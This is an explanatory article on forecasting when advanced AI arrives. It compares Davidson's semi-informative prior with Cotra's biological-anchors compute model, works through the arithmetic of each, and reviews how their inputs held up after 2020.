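# Combining outside-view priors with compute models to forecast when advanced AI arrives

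## What are the two kinds of forecast, and why combine them?

Researchers who build explicit models of when advanced AI will arrive mostly use one of two methods. Some treat AI as one more ambitious research programme and ask how long such programmes usually take. Others estimate how much computation it would take to train an advanced AI system and when somebody could afford it.

The answers lie far apart. In a 2023 review of AI forecasts, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, compared five such models, and its staff gave most of their trust to two. Both came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from AI. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 draft report called *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, estimated the computation and its price. Her colleague Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked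 from the record of research programmes. Epoch AI's summary of the two forecasts gives these probabilities of arrival:

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | After 2100 or never | Year the probability reaches 10% | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's compute model | 8% | 47% | 78% | 22% | 2031 | 2052 |
| Davidson's semi-informative prior | 6% | 11% | 20% | 80% | 2044 | after 2100 |

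The "after 2100 or never" column is 100% minus the probability for 2100. The table is a 2023 snapshot of work from 2020 and 2021, used below as a worked example and not as a current forecast. The review also lists an updated personal forecast that Cotra made two years after her report, with 15%, 60% and 97% for the same three dates. Where a report gave no figure for a date, Epoch AI interpolated one, so the figures are not reliable to the percentage point.

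Each row describes an arrival-date distribution, meaning the probability that the technology will have arrived by each year. This probability can only rise or stay level over time, and it need not reach 100%, because the technology may never arrive. Subtracting the probability for an earlier year from that for a later year gives the probability of arrival between them. The two forecasts almost agree about the years before 2030, but for 2030 to 2050 Cotra's model gives 39% and Davidson's gives 5%. The probability of arrival after 2100 or never, called the long-tail mass, is 22% in Cotra's model and 80% in Davidson's.

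The other three models in the review show much the same split. One is based on the number of insights that AI research may still lack, and another on how often the world economy has jumped to a faster mode of growth. Both start from broad historical patterns and give 8% by 2050 and between 15% and 21% by 2100. The third, which estimates when engineers could scan a human brain and run it on a computer, gives 25% by 2050 and 88% by 2100. The only exception to the pattern is 2030, for which the brain-scanning model gives 1%, the lowest figure of the five.

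### Outside view and inside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the two approaches, and Kahneman illustrated them with a project of his own that went badly. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. *Beware the ‘inside view’* recounts that after about a year of work, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that roughly 40% had never finished and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Fox already knew all this when he made his own guess of about two years.

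The book took eight more years, and the ministry never used it. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's answer a fluke and does not offer it as proof. He argues more generally that a well-chosen group of similar cases gives a rough range for the answer, and that a forecast built from the details of a plan can fall entirely outside that range.

The guess of two years was an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case, here the number of chapters planned and the time the first ones had taken. Fox's answer was an outside view, a forecast based on the record of comparable cases alone. It was also a crude arrival-date distribution, with no chance of finishing before year seven, a 60% chance of finishing by year ten and a 40% chance of never finishing.

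Long before the labels became common, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described an "internal" and an "external" approach to prediction in *Intuitive Prediction*, a technical report for the American defence research agency, and explained why the internal approach tends to produce dates that are too early. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out, the weather holds and nothing else goes wrong. Each disturbance is unlikely, but if there are ten independent ones, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is about 65%. A planner who considers them one at a time will dismiss all ten. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* cites an early use of the present terms in Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which blamed the inside view for over-optimistic forecasts. It adds that people have since stretched the meaning of "outside view"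 well beyond base rates.

Davidson uses the narrower sense. His forecaster may know that a serious academic field aiming to build AGI began in 1956, how many researchers and how much computation it has used since, and that it has not succeeded. He excludes everything about how the technology works, including estimates of the computation AGI would need, comparisons between AI systems and the brain, and AI researchers' opinions. Cotra's model is built largely from the information he excludes.

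An outside view of AGI may not be possible. Kahneman and Tversky thought that some questions, such as when an effective cure for leukaemia would be found, have almost no comparable cases, so the expert must rely on the particulars. AGI looks more like the cure than like a textbook. Davidson responds by using loose reference classes, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and admits that choosing the classes and relating them to AGI is highly subjective. His classes are loose enough that his probability of AGI by 2100 ranges from 5% to 35% depending on the inputs. Even 35% is less than half of Cotra's 78%, so the gap in the table does not depend on his choosing a value in the middle of his range.

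A forecaster can drop the base rate when the other evidence is firm enough. Davidson gives the example that nobody needs a base rate for the next iPhone's release once the date is public. The evidence about computation is much less firm. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview about her report, Cotra told Daniel Filan (2021) that her estimate of the computation required spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She added that developers might be able to afford the computation and still lack the data and training environments they need. The planning research would lead one to expect a compute model to omit requirements like these.

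Relying on Davidson alone also has a drawback. His rules exclude even the modest argument, available in 2021, that AGI would not arrive before 2023 because the best systems were still some way off. Most people would want a forecast to use that information. The two are worth combining because each leaves out something relevant and neither is good enough to replace the other.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

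One way to combine them is to use Bayes' rule. In this rule, the prior is the probability a forecaster gives each possibility before seeing a piece of evidence. The likelihood is how probable that evidence would be if a given possibility were true. The posterior is the forecaster's revised probability after taking the evidence into account.

Take a textbook team like Kahneman's, and ask only whether it will ever finish. Fox's record supplies the prior: 60% that it will, 40% that it won't. Three years later the team has a complete first draft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the teams that eventually finish have a draft by year three, against 30% of the teams that never finish. Those two percentages are the likelihoods. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives:

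- finishes: 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48
- never finishes: 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12

The products add up to 0.60, but probabilities have to add up to 1, so the forecaster divides each product by 0.60. The posterior is 80% that the team finishes and 20% that it doesn't.

Only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, so 8% and 3% would give the same posterior. If the evidence is equally probable either way, the prior should not change. Kahneman's colleagues made roughly the mistake of updating on such evidence when they were encouraged by their outline and first chapters. Fox was describing teams at the same stage, including the ones that later gave up, so having got that far was no reason to move away from 60%.

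Kahneman and Tversky pointed out in 1977 that a base rate is not automatically a prior, because a base rate is defined by the kind of data it consists of, while a prior is defined by the forecaster having it first. A forecaster with both a base-rate forecast and a compute model therefore has to decide what role each will play. Kahneman advised starting from the base rate and adjusting it for what one knows about the case. In his example, a sensible first guess at the height of a woman in New York is the average for women in the city, and the guess should go up if we learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team.

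### Two ways to put the forecasts together

In a linear average, the forecaster gives each forecast a weight and, for every date, adds up the weighted probabilities. Each weight represents how likely that model's assumptions are to be right. Epoch AI gave this justification when it averaged the models in its review.

To combine the two forecasts with a Bayesian update, the forecaster multiplies the outside-view probability of each arrival date by how likely the compute model's evidence would be if that date were correct, then rescales the results to total 1.

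Davidson's report suits the second treatment. He describes his distribution as a starting point to hold before looking at evidence about how AI works, and says further evidence could change it.

### The forecasts have different targets

Davidson forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Cotra forecasts transformative AI (TAI), AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measures that effect by economic growth. TAI would make the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She bases the factor of ten on the Industrial Revolution, when growth rose from roughly 0.1% a year to roughly 1%, as she explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting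 Transformative Artificial Intelligence*.

TAI is easier to reach than AGI. Cotra told Filan that a program able to do a remote worker's job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person would be enough to transform the economy, but that one with gaps in its abilities might be enough too. So TAI should come no later than AGI, and probably somewhat earlier. Two forecasters who agreed on every fact about AI would still give different dates if one was forecasting AGI and the other TAI. Cotra's model estimates the year in which a developer could afford to train a transformative system, and she uses that year as a stand-in for the year TAI arrives.

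The difference in definitions probably explains little of the gap. Anyone who accepts both rows of the table at face value, 78% for TAI by 2100 and 20% for AGI by 2100, must also believe there is at least a 58% chance that AI transforms the world economy this century without AGI appearing. This would be a strange view, since Cotra called one concept "slightly broader" than the other. *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*, Epoch AI's summary of her report, suggests that Cotra would probably have used the same biological comparisons under a somewhat different definition of TAI, in which case her dates would hardly have changed. Epoch AI averaged the forecasts but warned readers that they were forecasts of slightly different things.

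### Where the disagreement matters

An average must fall between the forecasts that go into it. The forecasts in the table span only two percentage points for 2030, so almost any way of combining them would give a similar number. They span 36 points for 2050 and 58 for 2100. Epoch AI attributes most of the gap at later dates to the outside-view models' long tails, which put substantial probability on dates centuries away. It interprets those tails as futures in which AI still needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. Inside-view models extrapolate inputs that researchers already understand, so they give such futures less probability.

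The middle decades are also where the forecast affects what people do. Cotra told Filan that the most important question for Open Philanthropy was whether TAI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If it did, the organisation could fund work aimed at particular AI developers and kinds of system, because it could guess which ones would matter. If the plausible dates were 40 to 80 years away, she expected it to talk less about AI and put more into slow, broad efforts such as work with high school students. Davidson focused on 2036 partly because Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had in 2016 put the chance of TAI within 20 years above 10%. Davidson's central estimate for the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

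## How does the semi-informative prior turn decades without AGI into a probability?

Davidson starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of the last N days. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, which is far too confident if N is three. Laplace treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and assumed that before any days are counted, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that the sun will rise tomorrow. This is the same as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the share of days with a sunrise.

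For AGI the record consists of failures. By the end of 2020 the field had tried for 64 years without success. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure makes 66 trials with one success, so the chance for 2021 is 1/66. If 2021 fails too, the chance for 2022 is 1/67, and so on. The chance that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Everything cancels except 65/81, which leaves 16/81, or about 20%, for AGI by the end of 2036. (Davidson's printed product has one factor too many, but he also rounds to 20%.)

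He thinks 20% is too high because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any failures, gives a 50% chance that the first year of AI research produces AGI and a 91% chance that the first ten years do. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed in their first year, and starting with probabilities that high leaves the forecast too high even after 64 failures.

The early figures also depend on the length of a trial. The chance of AGI in the first decade becomes 99% with one-month trials and 83% with two-year trials, because the first trial has a 50% chance of success however long it lasts. By 2020 trial length makes almost no difference, since 768 failed months give the same 20% chance of AGI by 2036 as 64 failed years. The case against the 20% therefore rests on the 50% chance assigned to the first trial.

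### Four inputs and a formula

Davidson keeps the series of trials and lets the forecaster choose four things that the calculation above took for granted.

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the very first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes is the number of imaginary successes that the forecaster counts before the real record starts. Laplace's rule uses one. The more she counts, the less each real failure moves her.
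- The regime start-time is the date from which failures count as evidence, here 1956.
- The trial definition settles what counts as one attempt, here a calendar year.

Call the number of virtual successes α, the number of virtual failures β and the number of real failures n. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the share of successes among all trials, real and imaginary, which is α/(α + β + n). Before any real failures this share is α/(α + β), the first-trial probability. Write γ for its inverse, so that a first-trial probability of 1/300 means γ = 300. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by α gives the formula at the centre of the report:

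E(p) = 1/(γ + n/α)

Here p is the fixed, unknown chance that any one trial succeeds, and E(p) is the forecaster's current estimate of it. The denominator adds γ, which reflects how hard AGI looked before anyone tried, to n/α, which reflects the failures since. In Laplace's version γ is 2 and n/α is 64, so nearly all the scepticism comes from the failures.

Davidson's central values are γ = 300 and α = 1. After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance that AGI does not arrive in any of the 16 years from 2021 through 2036 is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which cancels to 363/379. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore 16/379, or 4.2%.

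The 64 years without AGI lower the probability by only one percentage point, since a forecaster who ignored them and used 1/300 for every year would get 5.2%. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. In his framework, anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have believed at the outset that AGI would take many hundreds of years.

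If 2026 ends without AGI, n is 70 and the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/370. The chance over the ten years from 2027 to 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%. Most of the drop from 4.2% comes from counting six fewer years, because the chance for each year has barely changed.

The number of virtual successes has little effect on the forecast within reasonable limits. Davidson considers a forecaster who starts at 1/100 a year and then sees 50 failures. With one virtual success, her estimate falls to 1/150. With 0.1, it falls to 1/600, which he considers an overreaction to a fairly unsurprising run of failures. With ten, it falls only to 1/105, which he considers too stubborn. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. In the central case, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 3.6% with 0.5 virtual successes and 4.2% with one.

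The estimate looks more sensitive to the start-time. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting every year since then as a failure cuts the probability of AGI by 2036 to 0.22%. Davidson replies that a year in ancient Mesopotamia should count for less than a year now. When he weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the probability rises to about 3%. If the count instead starts in 2000, when a computer comparable to the brain first became affordable, the probability is 4.8%.

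### Where the 1/300 comes from

The remaining input is the first-trial probability, which largely determines the result and which Davidson calls the hardest to set. He draws on four reference classes to estimate it.

| Reference class | What he takes from it | First-trial probability (per year) | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
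| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten attempts, of which he expects fewer than half of one to succeed in a decade | Below 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | How long mathematicians took to settle them | About 1/170 | Least |

The conservative reading in the first row is the central estimate. With one virtual success, 1/300 means that a field like AI has a 25% chance of reaching its main goal within a century (100/399). The 11 examples are all successes, and Davidson says he tried to correct for that. He describes all four arguments as fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. His preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100 gives a 2036 figure between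 1.5% and 8.9%.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the report, mistakenly gives the report's best-guess first-trial probability as 4%. The best guess is 1/300, which implies a 4% probability of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would imply about 15%.

### Counting researchers and computation instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit of effort when a field is growing quickly. Davidson's second definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He justifies it with a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the rate of technological progress is proportional to the number of researchers times the current level of technology raised to the power φ. If φ is below 1, as evidence from twentieth-century research suggests, each 1% increase in total effort raises the level of technology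 by a fixed percentage, which is about 2% if φ = 0.5. If every 1% rise in the level of technology is equally likely to bring AGI, then every 1% increase in total effort is also equally likely to bring it.

Davidson sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at an ordinary rate would get the same answer as before. He takes the ordinary rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research from 1930 to 2014, and uses about 11% for AI, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers. At those rates, one year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years of trials. The 64 years of failure then count as about 160 and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40, so the probability is roughly 40/(300 + 160 + 39), or 8%. The extra failures lower the probability, but the extra attempts raise it by more. His data on the growth of AI research are poor, with estimates from 3%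 to 21% a year.

The third definition is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to train a single AI system. To convert research effort into computation, he uses an OpenAI analysis, which found that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings while total research effort roughly doubled, so he treats one doubling of effort as equivalent to about five doublings of computation. He then assumes that computation will become 100 times cheaper between 2020 and 2036. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 7% if the largest training run costs $100 million by that year and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Versions that use estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution give higher probabilities, partly because they start counting failures much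 later, and they bring his central estimate to 15%.

| Trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The figures are for AGI by 2036, and the columns to the right also assume faster growth in researchers and spending. Changing what counts as an attempt nearly quadruples the central figure, from 4% to 15%.

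Davidson initially gives 30% weight to each kind of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI cannot be built, then updates these weights on the failure to build it so far. His overall estimate is an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. For his low estimate for 2036, 1%, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000 and gives no weight to computation. For his high estimate, 18%, he uses a first-trial probability of 1/100, mostly late start-times and a $100 billion training run.

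On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky adds an intermediate figure, 13% by 2060. The curve flattens after 2036 because Davidson assumes that growth in the number of researchers slows from 11% a year to about 4% and that spending on the largest training run stays at $1 billion. Karnofsky takes the report to mean that, because AI has a short history and rapidly increasing investment, people "shouldn't be too surprised" if transformative AI comes soon.

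The 8% estimate assumes only that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. Davidson calculated that if it had still not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%. Someone who accepts his inputs and uses the prior in 2026 should start from about that figure.

### The long tail

A distribution built this way leaves a lot of probability for the very distant future. The table shows the chance, as seen from 1956 with a first-trial probability of 1/300, that AGI takes longer than a given number of years. The first two columns of percentages are Davidson's. The last is a simple calculation for comparison, which assumes the yearly chance of AGI stays at 1/300 no matter how many years pass without it.

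| Years of effort | 1 virtual success | 0.5 virtual successes | Fixed chance of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 67% | 71% | 61% |
| 300 | 50% | 58% | 37% |
| 600 | 33% | 45% | 13% |
| 1,200 | 20% | 33% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 12% | about 0% |

The columns diverge because the annual chance of success in Davidson's model falls with each failure. After 1,000 years of failed research, we should suspect that this chance is well below 1/300 and expect the problem to remain unsolved for much longer. With one virtual success, the probability of no AGI after n years is 299/(299 + n). Once n is much larger than 299, this is close to 299/n, a power law in which doubling the time halves the probability. With half a virtual success, the tail is heavier, and each doubling reduces the probability by only about 30%.

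By 2020, 64 of those years had passed without AGI, which makes late dates more likely than the table shows. The chance that AGI takes more than 300 years in total rises from 50% to about 61%.

In the researcher-year version, the chance of no AGI falls strangely slowly once the number of researchers stops growing. In Davidson's example, that number grows by 12.9% a year until 2100 and then stays level. The chance of no AGI is 35% after 300 years of effort and still 28% after 1.2 million years. A trial in this version is a 1% increase in total effort, so with a constant workforce each trial takes longer than the last. After a million years of work, the next trial takes about ten thousand years.

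None of these versions allows for AGI being impossible, because each would eventually give a probability of 100% if the inputs grew without limit. Davidson therefore adds "impossible" to the mixture separately, with the 10% initial weight. That weight grows as failures accumulate, since every attempt would fail if AGI could not be built. On calendar-year trials alone, 64 failures raise it from 10% to about 12%, so most of the 80% that he leaves for "after 2100 or never" is the probability that AGI arrives after 2100.

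### What the prior leaves out

Davidson excludes evidence about the technology itself, the opinions of AI researchers, guesses at what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come, and claims about physical limits or theorems in computer science. He uses the OpenAI analysis to set his exchange rate, though he admits his rules don't strictly allow it.

The framework cannot make good use of an end-point, meaning a level of effort by which AGI will almost certainly exist. This exclusion comes from the mathematics and would remain even if Davidson relaxed his rules. He gives the example of someone who is sure that AGI needs at least 10²⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit for counting computation) and 90% confident that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. Suppose that each tenfold increase is one trial and that there is one virtual success. The distribution has such a long tail that, to leave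 only 10% of the probability beyond 10⁴⁰, it must put most of the rest near the start. It then gives a more than 50% chance of AGI by 10²³ FLOP, which the person's beliefs do not support. In such cases, Davidson recommends a distribution that gives every tenfold increase between the two limits the same probability.

Compute models can provide an upper limit on the computation AGI could need, but adjusting a parameter in Davidson's formula is the wrong way to add that limit to his prior.

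### Other outside views

Epoch AI's comparison included two other outside-view models. The insights-based model, from a small research collective called the Median Group, starts from the share of the necessary insights that researchers have already found. It therefore depends on an estimate of the fraction of progress made, a kind of estimate Davidson refuses to use. It gives a 4% probability by 2030, does not reach 10% until 2060, and puts the median after the year 3000.

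The phase-transition model treats economic growth as a series of steady exponential phases, with the Industrial Revolution as one jump between them, and estimates when the next jump will come. It gives a 3% probability by 2030 and reaches 10% in 2042, two years before Davidson's prior.

The economic record can also fit other models of growth. In the discussion of *phase transitions and agi*, a LessWrong forum post, contributors contrasted the sequence of steady phases with the economist Michael Kremer's model, in which growth keeps accelerating because more people produce more ideas. Falling birth rates broke that pattern, and AI that can replace workers might restore it. One contributor dismissed endless acceleration as wishful thinking and expected one more jump followed by diminishing returns, and also agreed that the history of growth is a fairly weak reason to expect a transformation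 within the next 100 years.

The three models give similarly low figures for 2050 and 2100, which is some evidence that Davidson's figures are not a quirk of his formula. This evidence is limited, though, because all three models extrapolate from a long record in which such breakthroughs were rare.

### Objections and replies

Research builds on itself, and nobody could have produced AGI in 1957, but the basic model treats research as independent attempts with a fixed chance of success. This makes AGI most likely to arrive in the first year. Davidson accepts this criticism and tests how much it matters by modeling AGI as a set of separate tasks, all of them necessary, each with its own prior. He adjusts the inputs so that the chance of AGI within the first century of research stays the same. AGI then becomes very unlikely in the early years, and the probability moves to later decades. This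 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and to 6.9% with 100.

The result depends on knowing nothing about how many tasks are left. If we knew that two independent tasks were still unsolved after 64 years, AGI by 2036 would require solving both, and its probability would drop sharply. With Laplace's optimistic 50% for the first trial, Davidson gets the familiar 20% for one remaining task, 4% for two, 0.8% for three and 0.03% for five. He regards the assumption of independence as extreme, because it implies that we would learn nothing about the last three tasks out of 1,000 from having solved the other 997. Still, the example shows that reliable information about the remaining tasks could improve a forecast a lot, and Davidson's rules exclude all such information.

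He also replies more generally that the trials are a convenient way to generate a distribution over the total effort AGI will need, and that the forecaster could adopt that distribution directly without believing in the trials. He argues that any other reasonable distribution with the same starting probability, the same response to failure and the same forecasts of inputs would change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two. He calls the argument inconclusive and lists about a dozen distributions that he did not examine properly.

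The reference classes are harder to defend. "Ambitious" and "serious" are vague, and reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would imply much lower probabilities. Davidson replies that several weak arguments can together narrow the range even if none deserves much trust alone. He also argues that alchemy differs from AI in ways the inputs can represent. No serious scientific field is pursuing alchemy, its record of failure is far longer, and the initial weight on its being impossible should be higher.

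He also concedes that a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI would barely change his method's result, since nobody's sense of what counts as an ambitious technology is that precise. A forecaster who applies the prior to transformative AI will therefore have to adjust it by judgement.

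## How does a compute model turn a training requirement into a date?

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, which is the kind of estimate that Davidson rules out. She then uses trends in algorithms, hardware prices and spending to work out the year in which some developer could pay for each possible requirement.

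### Six comparisons with the brain

Cotra takes the human brain as proof that a finite amount of computation can produce general intelligence. It is unclear which amount to count, so she makes six comparisons, which she calls biological anchors.

The lifetime anchor estimates the computation one person's brain performs from birth to adulthood. A brain that performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP a second performs 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. That is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. Human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, so Cotra puts the median requirement about a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. The evolution anchor estimates the computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons. At roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a second, the total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

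Three neural network anchors lie between these two and receive most of the probability weight. They assume a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP to process what a person processes in one second. Training runs the model on many pieces of experience, so the total FLOP required is the FLOP per second of experience, times the length of each piece in seconds, times the number of pieces.

Cotra estimates the number of pieces from how data needs have grown with the size of existing networks. The length of each piece, which she calls the effective horizon, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped. It might be a second for predicting the next word of a text and years for learning a profession. In the medium case the median horizon is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, and her figures imply about 10¹⁴ pieces. Multiplying 10¹⁶ by 32,000 and 10¹⁴ gives about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.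 She calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

The genome anchor assumes the same running speed and a horizon of years, but a far smaller model, with one parameter for each of the human genome's 750 million bytes.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | Most that better algorithms can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸, after the discount described below | 5% | 100-fold |
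| Short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 1,000-fold |
| Medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁸ | 15% | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 100,000-fold |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% | – |

Each weight is Cotra's judgement of the probability that the smallest sufficient amount of computation is close to that anchor's estimate. She treats the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default because it assumes an ordinary network and no shortcuts in training. She is about 80% confident that the amount it estimates, or less, would be enough, though she can see how someone might put the probability at a third.

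She also uses evidence from machine learning. For example, she calculates that if the genome anchor were right, training a mouse-sized model to learn new video games quickly would have cost about $2 million in 2020. Nobody had managed it, which she counts against that anchor.

### Requirements already met, and requirements out of reach

Some of the lower estimates of the training requirement were already affordable when Cotra wrote. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. If that much computation, or a few orders of magnitude more, were enough, she would expect some company to have already trained a transformative model, or at least one with a massive economic effect. She therefore gives no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP. She discounts requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, by less as they rise, and does not discount those above 10²⁷.

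The discount removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of any other's. Cotra describes it as a loose approximation to a Bayesian update. Her distribution therefore already reflects the fact that nobody had built TAI by 2020, as does Davidson's count of 64 failed years.

At the other end, she leaves a 10% chance that even about 10⁴¹ FLOP would not be enough. She thinks 25% would be defensible but cannot see how someone would defend 50%. Her main reason for keeping the figure low is that machine learning has matched some animal abilities, such as recognising objects, with vastly less computation than evolution used. For comparison, AlphaStar's training run used less computation than one second of evolution.

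In those cases, the model assumes that TAI does not arrive this century, which accounts for 10 of the 22 percentage points that Cotra's forecast assigns to "after 2100 or never". The other 12 come from requirements inside the anchors, presumably at the expensive end, that nobody can afford by 2100. She gives no dates for the first 10 points, so anyone who combines her forecast with Davidson's centuries-long tail has to decide how to interpret them.

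The model also leaves out wars, regulation, a collapse in AI funding, and routes to TAI other than one large training run. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* reports her view that these omissions make the early probabilities too high, because of unforeseen bottlenecks, and the late ones too low, because researchers will probably have found other routes by then.

### One requirement, one year

The medium-horizon median requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Cotra assumes that better algorithms halve it every two years until they have cut it 1,000-fold. Ten halvings from 2020 bring the requirement to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2040.

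The model also estimates how much computation a developer can afford. It assumes that the most expensive training run of 2025 costs $1 billion and that a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Spending then doubles every two years and FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half, so affordable computation grows by a factor of about 1.87 a year. At that rate, it takes 18 years to grow 75,000-fold and reach the required 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which gives a date of 2043. The model also caps spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Spending reaches that cap in about 2042, which delays the date to about 2044.

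Cotra's calculation would give a later year than this simpler one, because in her model growth slows gradually as it nears each ceiling. She repeats the calculation for the whole range of requirements. The probability of arrival by a given year is the total probability of the requirements affordable by then. The result is the forecast compared with Davidson's at the start. She rounded its median from 2052 to 2050 and considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

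### Why most of the probability falls within a few decades

While all three trends continue, the computation a developer can afford, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about 2.6-fold a year. That is a tenfold increase roughly every two and a half years, or eight powers of ten in about two decades. If a forecaster's estimates of the requirement span a factor of a million, the resulting dates therefore span only about 14 years.

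Effective compute cannot keep growing this fast. Once spending reaches its ceiling and algorithms have little room left to improve, only cheaper hardware and economic growth can add to it, and a tenfold increase takes seven or eight years. Hardware improvement levels off too. Cotra's model puts the probability that advanced AI arrives at almost 2% a year from 2030 to 2050 and about 0.6% a year for the rest of the century.

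Davidson's prior differs mostly in this speed, because he spreads the probability of AGI over far more computation than Cotra does and assumes growth slows after 2036.

### How the inputs have fared since 2020

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the model's inputs with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. It relies on a 2025 review by John Crox. Cotra's figures for spending and the price of computation were close, but she left out the length of training runs, which has also increased.

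The computation used in the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year. Starting from roughly 10²³ FLOP in 2020, that rate gives about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, the same order of magnitude as Cotra's figure for 2025. Epoch AI's long-run estimate is similar, at 4.2-fold a year since 2010, according to a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre.

Forecasting spending as well as Cotra did was not easy. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with strong prediction records) expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost about $35 million and spending to double only about every eight years. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 20% chance of TAI by 2050 instead of 47%. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* made this comparison and notes that the forecasters' own dates for TAI were later still.

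The large error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but according to Astral Codex Ten it roughly tripled each year. She relied mainly on the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson used for his exchange rate. That study implies about 70% a year, which she lowered because researchers can aim directly at a fixed benchmark but not yet at a transformative model. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching an old image classifier is an easy task. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input.

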